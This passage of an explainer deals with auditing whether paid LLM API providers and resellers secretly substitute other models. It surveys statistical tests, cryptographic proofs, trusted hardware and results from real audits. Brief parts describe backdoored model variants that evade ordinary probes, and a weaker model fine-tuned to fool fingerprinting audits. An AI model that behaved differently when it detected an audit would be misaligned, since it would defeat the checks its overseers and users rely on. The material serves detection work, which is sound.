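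*What the Middleman Delivers* (2026) simulated partial substitution against a test that measures how accurately an endpoint answers a bank of questions. When Claude Haiku or a GLM model supplied 25% of the answers, the test flagged every simulation, whether the claimed model was Claude Opus or OpenAI's Astra. When OpenAI's cheaper Luna stood in for Astra, the test flagged none of the simulations with 10% of answers replaced, 4% with 25% replaced, 78% with 50% replaced and all of them with 100% replaced. The level of substitution that Fang and colleagues could reliably detect with their factual questions also depended on the substitute, ranging from 15% to 55%.

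### Common methods under random substitution

*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) examines how well common model checks work when a provider tries to avoid detection. In most of the experiments, the provider substituted an 8-bit copy of the claimed model.

| Method | What they tried | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Text classifier | Telling four models from their 8-bit copies | 49–52% accuracy, where guessing gives 50% |
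| Asking the model about itself | Questions about its size and precision | Under 5% correct |
| Hamming test | 8-bit copies of two 70B Llama models on 20% of requests | About 5% power, no better than chance |
| Benchmark score | Llama 3 70B on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions | 78.2% for the original, 77.8% for the 8-bit copy |
| Exact match at temperature 0 | Answers from several providers compared with a local copy | No exact match on 100 prompts |

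They tried only the Hamming test on random mixtures. Its loss of power is expected, because its statistic estimates the square of the maximum mean discrepancy, which falls to 4% of its full value when the other model writes 20% of the answers. The text classifiers could not recognise the 8-bit copies even when the copies wrote every answer, and a mixture could only make detection harder. A mixture would also be hard to detect from benchmark scores. A full swap lowers Llama 3 70B's MMLU score by about 0.33 points, so a 20% share would lower it by about 0.07, which is less than the 0.14-point variation between repeated runs of the original model. Exact matching fails because it would reject every provider, including honest ones.

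Cai and colleagues consider log-probabilities the strongest evidence available without special hardware, although they give no error rates and saw the values vary between chips and serving software. Log-probabilities should still work well when the provider mixes models. If a single returned list of them is enough to recognise the substitute, 19 queries have a 95% chance of detecting a provider that uses it for 15% of requests. The verifier has to examine each list separately, because averaging them mixes the substitute's values with the claimed model's.

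### Substitution that depends on the request

We have assumed so far that the provider chooses at random which requests to send to the other model. Real routing probably follows some rule, and the provider may not intend to deceive anyone. Cai and colleagues mention providers that redirect requests to another version of a model when the requested one is overloaded.

Suppose an endpoint serves the substitute during a random 15% of hours, and half the substitute's answers are telltale. A verifier who sends 40 queries within one hour has only a 15% chance of catching it, because all 40 go to the same model. Sending the same 40 queries in 40 different hours raises the chance to 96%, though the test takes longer.

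Substitution is harder to detect when the provider chooses which requests to substitute based on their content. Let $s(x)$ be the probability that the provider sends request $x$ to the substitute. The verifier measures the average of $s$ over its probes, which may differ from the average over customers' requests. If the provider sends only long documents to the substitute, a test made of one-word questions will not detect the substitution, and its p-value will be valid only for one-word questions.

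The choice of probes can therefore matter more than the choice of statistic. *Trust from afar*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, used GPT-2, a small early language model, to study how many queries it takes to detect fine-tuned, compressed, adaptive and backdoored variants of a trusted copy. A backdoored model behaves normally until a particular trigger appears in the prompt. Detection depended mainly on the kind of prompt and less on how the model had been modified. One variant switched its behaviour and passed a test made of repeated tokens, but a single mixed challenge exposed it. A backdoored variant passed with every ordinary kind of prompt, but a single query designed with triggers in mind exposed it. The second result won't help a verifier who has no idea what the trigger might look like.

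### Why answers alone cannot settle the matter

Suppose the provider can recognise every audit request and answers those with the claimed model and all others with the substitute. The answers the verifier receives then have exactly the same distribution as answers from an honest endpoint. A test that rejects honest endpoints 5% of the time will also reject this one 5% of the time, however many queries it uses. Choosing a different statistic can't help, because any statistic is computed from the same answers. *Trust from afar* also concludes that no statistical test can by itself rule out switching during an audit.

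The literature on fairness calls this kind of behaviour "fairwashing". *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a provider using a biased model for its customers and an unbiased one under audit. A provider could also train the substitute to imitate the claimed model on known tests, without changing how it routes queries. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* cites work in which a weaker model fooled fingerprinting audits after being fine-tuned to do so.

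In practice a provider has to guess which requests are audits, and the guess is only as good as the difference between audits and ordinary traffic. Let $A$ be the distribution of the verifier's requests and $U$ that of ordinary users' requests. For any routing rule $s$, the average substituted share in the audit and in ordinary use can differ by at most the total variation distance between the two:

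$$\left|\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim A}\,s(x)-\mathbb{E}_{x\sim U}\,s(x)\,\right|\le \mathrm{TV}(A,U)$$

If customers get the substitute on 30% of requests, and the total variation distance between the distributions of probes and ordinary requests is 0.1, the verifier gets the substitute on at least 20% of its probes. If the two distributions are the same, the distance is zero, and the verifier gets the substitute as often as customers do. A probe that no customer would ever send gives no such guarantee, because the provider could always answer it with the claimed model and still serve customers the substitute.

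The inequality holds only if $x$ includes everything the provider can see, such as the account, the time, the settings and the earlier requests. The provider can therefore recognize an audit from repeated probes, even if each one looks ordinary. The rank test avoids repeats, but it gets less evidence from each query than tests that count one-word answers. By the earlier rough estimates, it needs 35 to 110 queries to detect a full substitution by a 4-bit copy. If the copy answers only 15% of queries, the square rule raises this to 1,600 to 4,900.

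A customer's own requests are the most natural probes. A customer of an open model can keep the answers from normal use and later rank them against a local copy's answers, without sending the endpoint any extra queries. For a closed model, the customer can send a random sample of the same requests to the official endpoint and compare the two sets of answers. Because the probes are ordinary traffic, the provider can't treat them differently from the customer's other requests. The result applies only to that customer and the period tested.

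Even ideal probes can miss a model that the provider substitutes for a small share of queries. If the verifier could recognise every substituted answer and found none in 40 queries, the upper limit on that share would still be 7.2%, at 95% confidence. If the verifier could recognise only half of the substitute's answers, the limit would be 14%.

### What a cryptographic proof adds

A provider can show that it isn't switching models by proving which one produced each answer. It first publishes a commitment, a short string computed from the model's weights that it can't later match to different weights. It then sends an answer with a proof that those weights produced it, which the client can check without having the weights. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) says that judging a model from its output alone is unreliable and presents such proofs as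 the solution. Recognising an audit no longer helps the provider, as long as customers can demand proofs for their real requests.

Until recently, this was far too slow for large models. Anchuri and colleagues cite about 15 minutes per proof for an earlier system with models of up to 13 billion parameters. Two systems from November 2026 are much faster:

| | FlashProve | Sable |
|---|---|---|
| Largest model tested | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion parameters, about 17 billion active per token | Qwen2.5-32B |
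| Speed on one GPU | About 110 tokens per second | 4,096 tokens in 92.5 seconds (about 44 per second) |
| Cost compared with ordinary serving | 72 to 94 times | 41 to 50 times |
| Size of one proof | 18.8 MB for 1,024 tokens | 135 MiB for 4,096 tokens |
| Time to check it | 17 to 21 seconds | 19 seconds |
| Hides the weights | Yes | No |

Most of the figures for FlashProve, which Anthropic built with outside researchers, come from Pogorelec (2026), *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*. The figures for Sable, including the price of 6.4 cents per proof, come from Solberg (2026), *Sable*. The two cost ratios use different baselines, so they don't show which system is more efficient.

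The systems also prove different things. A Sable proof covers the whole answer, including the random draws, which depend on a seed that the provider doesn't choose. By Solberg's account, a FlashProve proof normally covers a single token, the model's top choice after a given text. An optional check covers every token of a stored answer, but it applies a looser standard and doesn't verify the random sampling. Sable's proofs reveal some information about the computation, and about 20,000 of them would leak a closed model's weights, so for now Sable suits open models.

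Both systems' proofs cover a version of the model that uses only integer arithmetic, because ordinary floating-point results vary with the hardware and the batch. The integer version is a slightly different model, and Sable's picks the same top token as the usual 16-bit Qwen2.5-32B at 86.3% of positions. A provider therefore has to serve the integer version, and its customers have to accept it as the claimed model. The commitment must also be to the right model. Anyone can recompute Sable's commitment for a model with open weights, but users of a closed model depend on the developer to publish the correct one.

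The FlashProve team proved the protocol secure in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics, but Pogorelec notes that this doesn't guarantee that the paper, the Lean version and the running code all match.

A customer can ask for proofs of a random sample of answers, as long as the provider has to commit to its answers before it learns which ones it must prove. If another model serves 15% of requests, 19 proofs will detect it with 95% probability, however the provider chose those requests. At Sable's price, 19 proofs cost about $1.22. Proving 1% of all answers at 50 times the normal cost would raise the provider's computing bill by about half.

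Anchuri and colleagues speed up each proof by checking only a small part of the computation. The provider commits to all the model's intermediate values. The verifier then picks a random path through the network, from an output back to the input, and checks that each value on it follows from the values before it. Checking isolated values at random worked badly because the differences between two models tended to appear only in the late layers. Producing such a proof takes milliseconds, but the guarantee is weaker because it covers only substitutes that behave very differently from the claimed model, so a quantized copy might pass. The experiments used an image classifier and Llama-2-7B, and none of the team's attempted forgeries succeeded.

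### Trusted hardware

Some recent chips can run a model in a sealed environment and sign a statement about what is running there. According to *AViD Workshop 2026*, a report from the research organisation FAR.AI, such a statement can show that nobody has tampered with the code and that the expected model is loaded. Cai and colleagues measured how much this protection slows the server by running Llama 3 8B on an Nvidia H100 chip with and without it. The protected server produced 2.9% fewer tokens per second with 64 simultaneous requests and 15% fewer with a single request. The wait for the first token was 9–16% longer.

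This takes far less computation than a proof, but customers have to trust the chip's manufacturer. They also need to know that their requests reach the sealed environment, since a provider could otherwise show them a statement from one machine and answer from another. The statement is useful only if customers can identify the signed code and weights, so Cai and colleagues call for open-source serving software and a way to check the fingerprints of the weights.

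## What have tests of real services found?

Since 2024, researchers have run these tests on paid services. The first audits covered companies that host open models, such as Meta's Llama. Most audits from 2026 cover resellers, including services that *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) calls "shadow APIs". Shadow APIs sell access to closed models, even in countries the developers don't serve, without disclosing where they get that access.

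The table lists the main audits in order of date. A flagged endpoint is one that failed the audit's own test.

| Audit | Endpoints | Queries per endpoint | Reference | Level | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues, summer 2024 | 31 | 250 or 650 in each of ten samples | Meta's weights | 1% | 11 (35%) |
| Zhu and colleagues, 2025 | 4 | 100 in each of 500 runs | Local copy | 5% | 2 (50%) |
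| Zhang and colleagues, published March 2026 | 24 | 8 in the standard form of the test | Official endpoints | None set | 11 (46%) |
| Fang and colleagues, 2026 | 28 | About 23 to 70 | One chosen provider per model | 5% | 7 (25%) |
| Parikh, October 2026, identification | 96 | 384 | Stored answers from 94 models | None set | 4 (4%) |
| Parikh, October 2026, comparison with peers | 96 | The same 384 | Other providers of the same model | 5%, corrected for multiple tests | 22 (23%) |
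| *What the Middleman Delivers*, October 2026 | 36 | 135 | Official endpoints | 5%, corrected for multiple tests | 14 (39%) |

### Llama hosts in 2024 and 2025

Gao and colleagues tested nine companies that hosted Llama models. They accepted both 32-bit and 16-bit weights, so an endpoint failed only if its answers differed from those of both versions in at least five of ten samples. With each sample tested at the 1% level, an endpoint serving the claimed model at either precision would almost never fail.

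Perplexity failed on all four models, Amazon Bedrock on three, Groq on two, and Fireworks and Replicate on one each. The other four companies passed. Prompts from Wikipedia exposed eight of the 11 failures. Programming and chat prompts, which the team used only for the two smaller models, exposed the other three.

These failures don't show that anyone swapped models. Perplexity's version of Llama-3 8B differed from Meta's weights about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo did, but its answers also varied less than they should have, which a lower temperature could explain. One of the three researchers, Percy Liang, co-founded Together AI, which passed. The team says it worked independently and didn't show any provider the results before publication.

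Zhu and colleagues tested four endpoints at three companies. Their rank test rejected Llama-3.2 3B in 96% of runs at Nebius and 99% at Novita. It rejected Mistral 7B at Hugging Face in 19% of runs and Gemma-2 9B at Nebius in 31%. Both counted as passes because the rates were below half. The same two models failed only about 6% of runs when the team ran them on a different chip, so these endpoints probably differed slightly from the reference too. The Hamming test flagged the Mistral endpoint, but only because of the missing space described earlier.

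### Resellers in 2026

Zhang and colleagues found 17 shadow APIs in the code behind 187 research papers, 116 of which had passed peer review. They audited eight models at each of three popular services using LLMmap, the eight-prompt classifier. Eleven of the 24 endpoints failed, and three more were unusually far from the official model.

LLMmap's verdicts are weak evidence by themselves. In the later check by Fang and colleagues, it misidentified the model at 5 of 16 honest endpoints, and at that rate 7 or 8 of 24 honest endpoints would fail. Zhang's team may have had a lower error rate because it trained its own fingerprint database. The benchmark results are stronger evidence. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 84% of questions correctly on a medical benchmark through Google's endpoint, but only about 37% through each of the three resellers. That drop is too large to be chance, though a changed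 setting might have caused it.

In *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways*, Lin, Wan and colleagues (2026) audited ten resellers and reported undisclosed model substitutions, lost conversation history and charges that differed from the announced prices. Their memory test is a 25-turn conversation in which the user states a preference, changes it midway and asks for it at the end. A reseller that secretly drops old messages to save tokens can fail this test even if it serves the right model.

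Fang and colleagues ran their knowledge-boundary test at six relays and flagged seven of 28 endpoints. Six of the seven offered Claude Opus 4.6 or Claude Sonnet 4.6, the most expensive models in the audit. None of the 13 endpoints for GPT-5.4, DeepSeek-V3.2 or Gemini 3 Flash was flagged. At one relay, the Opus endpoint's answers differed from the stored answers on 47.9% of questions, compared with 4.3% for the reference itself. Two other flagged Opus endpoints, at 8.2% and 9.0%, were close to the threshold. Testing five more relays brought the total to 12 flagged endpoints out of 42.

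At a 5% level, chance alone would produce at most one or two flags among 28 honest endpoints, so most of the seven flags probably reflect real differences. Price comparisons also support this. Among seven relays that sold Opus in both a cheap and a more expensive tier, the cheap tier failed at five and the expensive tier at one.

### Different answers, same model

Parikh audited 96 endpoints of 13 open models on OpenRouter for $7.20 in total and analysed the answers in two ways. The first analysis identified which of 94 known models each endpoint most resembled, and 92 endpoints matched the claimed model. The second compared each endpoint with other providers' endpoints for the same model and flagged 22, including the four mismatches and 18 that had matched the claimed model in the first analysis.

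Settings probably explain some of these differences. Of the 15 endpoints for DeepSeek V4 Flash, 11 reasoned before nearly every answer, three never did, and one did 38% of the time. The comparison can also flag an endpoint because of a problem in its peer group. Three endpoints offered Llama 4 Maverick, but one was serving Gemma 4. The comparison also flagged the other two, probably because each one's peer group included the Gemma endpoint.

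Even the four mismatches have different explanations:

- **Llama 4 Maverick.** The claimed model ranked 91st of 94. The endpoint called itself Gemma 4 in two of three replies, which is weak evidence. But it also billed 20, 43 and 24 input tokens for three messages, exactly as Gemma 4's own hosts did, while Maverick's other hosts billed 15, 40 and 21. On the day of the audit, four of ten requests for Maverick sent without choosing a provider came back with this endpoint's token counts.
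- **Kimi K2.5.** The answers matched the older Kimi K2. When Parikh turned off reasoning at other K2.5 endpoints, the three that gave usable answers matched Kimi K2 too, so this is probably a setting.
- **Mistral Small 3.2.** This was the developer's own endpoint. It may have served a newer release under the old name, or a hidden prompt of 12 tokens may have changed the answers.
- **DeepSeek V4 Flash.** The closest match was a Qwen model in one run and a Grok model in the next two, so the served model remains unknown.

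When a comparison test flags an endpoint, the result doesn't show why. To show that the endpoint serves another model, an auditor needs a good match with that model and, ideally, independent evidence such as token counts. Zhang and colleagues similarly use the term "deceptive model claim" only when the fingerprint matches a specific other model, and they add that even this doesn't establish the operator's intent.

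### Answers, tool calls and bills at 20 relays

*What the Middleman Delivers* examines relays that offer GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5 or both. The team asked each model 25 difficult questions five times and compared the share of correct answers with the official endpoint's. In early October 2026, 14 of 36 combinations of relay and model failed. The largest gap was for Opus, which got 41% right through one relay and 100% through the official endpoint.

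Seven of the ten relays that charged less than official prices had at least one flag, compared with two of the ten others. The p-value for this comparison is 0.07, so the link with price is plausible but not established. The test also treats five answers to the same question as independent, which probably makes its p-values too small.

The team repeated the audit 11 to 18 days later for all but one of the combinations. Nine of the 14 flags remained, five disappeared and two new ones appeared. Three of the five that disappeared had been based on gaps of less than nine percentage points. One of the new flags was for Astra at a relay charging the official price, where accuracy had fallen from the official level to 25 points below it. Some replies said that the 2025 Nobel Prize in Literature had not yet been awarded, but others answered the same question correctly. The relay may have sent part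 of its traffic to an older model.

In the first round of the audit, four relays returned tool calls even though the requests had disabled them. No relay did so in the second round, and the official endpoints never did. Such a response could lead a program that runs tool calls automatically to take an action its user had ruled out. The team also checked 3,332 replies to coding and setup requests for malicious additions and confirmed none.

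Billing was a more persistent problem. Five relays reported between 4,200 and 60,000 more input tokens than the official endpoint for identical requests. For one question, the official count was 36 tokens, while two relays reported 4,416. Either a hidden prompt or false accounting could explain the extra tokens. At the six relays where the team could read the account balance, the charges matched the reported tokens and listed prices to the cent. One of these six was also among the five that reported extra tokens, so its customers paid for them and could not have detected the extra charge by checking only the price per token.

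### Why the rates differ

The audits sampled different markets. Gao and colleagues tested well-known hosts of open models, while the 2026 relay audits looked at resellers of expensive closed models, where substitution saves more money. None of the samples was random. Zhang and colleagues chose popular services, and *What the Middleman Delivers* covers only relays that have an English interface and accept credit cards or PayPal. The results also depend on which models were tested. Claude models accounted for 10 of the 12 flags in the larger survey by Fang and colleagues, so an audit of the same relays without Claude would have raised only two.

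The same answers from the same endpoints can give different results under different null hypotheses. Parikh flagged 4% of endpoints when testing which model they resembled and 23% when testing whether they differed from their peers. The Hamming test that Gao and colleagues used is also sensitive to temperature changes, while the knowledge-boundary test tolerates most such changes.

A low rate of flags can mean that providers are honest or that the test is weak. The knowledge-boundary test tends to pass quantized models, so it would probably miss some of the changes that other audits count as failures. The relay study's questions rarely detect GPT-6 Luna when it answers a quarter or less of the requests for Astra.

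The rate also depends on whether the auditor counts endpoints or relays. Fang and colleagues flagged a quarter of the endpoints at the six relays they tested, but four of those relays had at least one flagged endpoint.

### How many accusations would be wrong?

When few providers cheat, about half of all accusations can be wrong, as in the random-number example at the start. If five of 100 endpoints cheat, a test with a 5% false-alarm rate and 90% power flags an average of $0.90\times5=4.5$ cheats and $0.05\times95=4.75$ honest endpoints.

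The balance between correct and wrong accusations depends heavily on how common cheating is. If one endpoint in 100 cheats, close to the one confirmed swap among Parikh's 96 endpoints, the auditor can expect 0.9 correct accusations and 4.95 wrong ones. If 40 cheat, the auditor can expect 36 correct and 3 wrong. An accusation based on the same test result is therefore much more likely to be correct against a relay in a market where fraud is common than against an established host.

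An auditor can limit the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of false alarms among all flags. The usual method is the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which both October audits used. The auditor sorts the $m$ p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest $k$ for which

$$p_{(k)}\le\frac{k}{m}\,q$$

and flags the $k$ endpoints with the smallest p-values. If the p-values are independent, the false discovery rate is at most $q$. With 100 endpoints and $q=5\%$, a single flag requires a p-value of 0.0005 or less, while five flags require all five p-values to be at most 0.0025.

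With this stricter threshold, the auditor misses more cheats unless they send more queries. They can instead keep the 5% level and retest flagged endpoints, as described earlier. The table gives the expected results for the 100 endpoints. The rows with false discovery control assume a normally distributed test statistic.

| Procedure | Queries | Correct accusations | Wrong accusations |
|---|---|---|---|
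| One test at the 5% level | 100% | 4.5 | 4.75 |
| False discovery rate of 5% | 100% | About 2.4 | About 0.2 |
| False discovery rate of 5%, twice the queries | 200% | About 4.5 | About 0.3 |
| Second independent test of flagged endpoints | 109% | 4.05 | 0.24 |

The second test is a much more efficient way to avoid wrong accusations, because only about nine endpoints need it. But it can't correct a faulty reference, so the two Maverick endpoints that Parikh flagged alongside the real swap would probably fail every repeat against the same peer group. If a flag disappears after a long delay, the auditor also can't tell whether the first result was a false alarm or the service has changed. In the relay study, five flags disappeared after two weeks.

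Whether false discovery control flags a model can depend on which tests the auditor corrects together. In the relay study, the team corrected each batch of first-round results separately, which gave Astra at one relay an adjusted p-value of 0.041 and a flag. When the team corrected all the retested combinations together, the adjusted p-value rose to 0.089 and Astra was no longer flagged at that relay.

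The procedure also controls errors only for the hypothesis it tests, that an endpoint differs from its peers. It allows for about one false flag of that kind among Parikh's 22. But 18 of the 22 flagged endpoints matched the claimed model, so an auditor who treated every flag as a substitution would be wrong about most of them.

### Before naming a provider

An accusation can cost an honest company its customers, so other people should be able to check it. Before naming a provider, an auditor should publish:

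- the hypothesis tested, and whether the evidence shows a different distribution of answers or a particular other model
- the source, date and settings of the reference
- the number of endpoints tested, including those that passed or gave no result, and any correction for multiple tests
- the false-alarm rate measured on endpoints known to be honest, preferably at several hosts
- the prompts and raw answers, with the time of each request
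- the result of a repeat test with a fresh reference
- the provider's reply, or the date on which the auditor asked for one

The published audits meet these standards to different degrees. Gao and colleagues named the companies and released their data. *What the Middleman Delivers* doesn't name the relays or publish the full answers, so outsiders can't rescore the answers. Fang and colleagues also withheld the relays' names but published a scrambled code for each, so they could later prove which relays they meant.

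Auditors disagree about when to contact a provider. Zhang and colleagues did not contact the shadow APIs during the audit or follow-up, because a warning might have changed the endpoints' behaviour. They informed the official developers and the researchers who had used the services, and received some acknowledgements. Parikh avoided this risk by contacting the provider after collecting the evidence but before publication.

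He sent the Maverick finding to the provider and OpenRouter on 14 October 2026. The provider replied that the endpoint served Meta's official 8-bit release of Llama 4 Maverick, but did not address the token counts. OpenRouter found the requests in its own records and reproduced those counts the next day. By 20 October the endpoint was no longer on OpenRouter. Nobody can repeat the test there, so the remaining evidence is the saved transcripts and OpenRouter's records.
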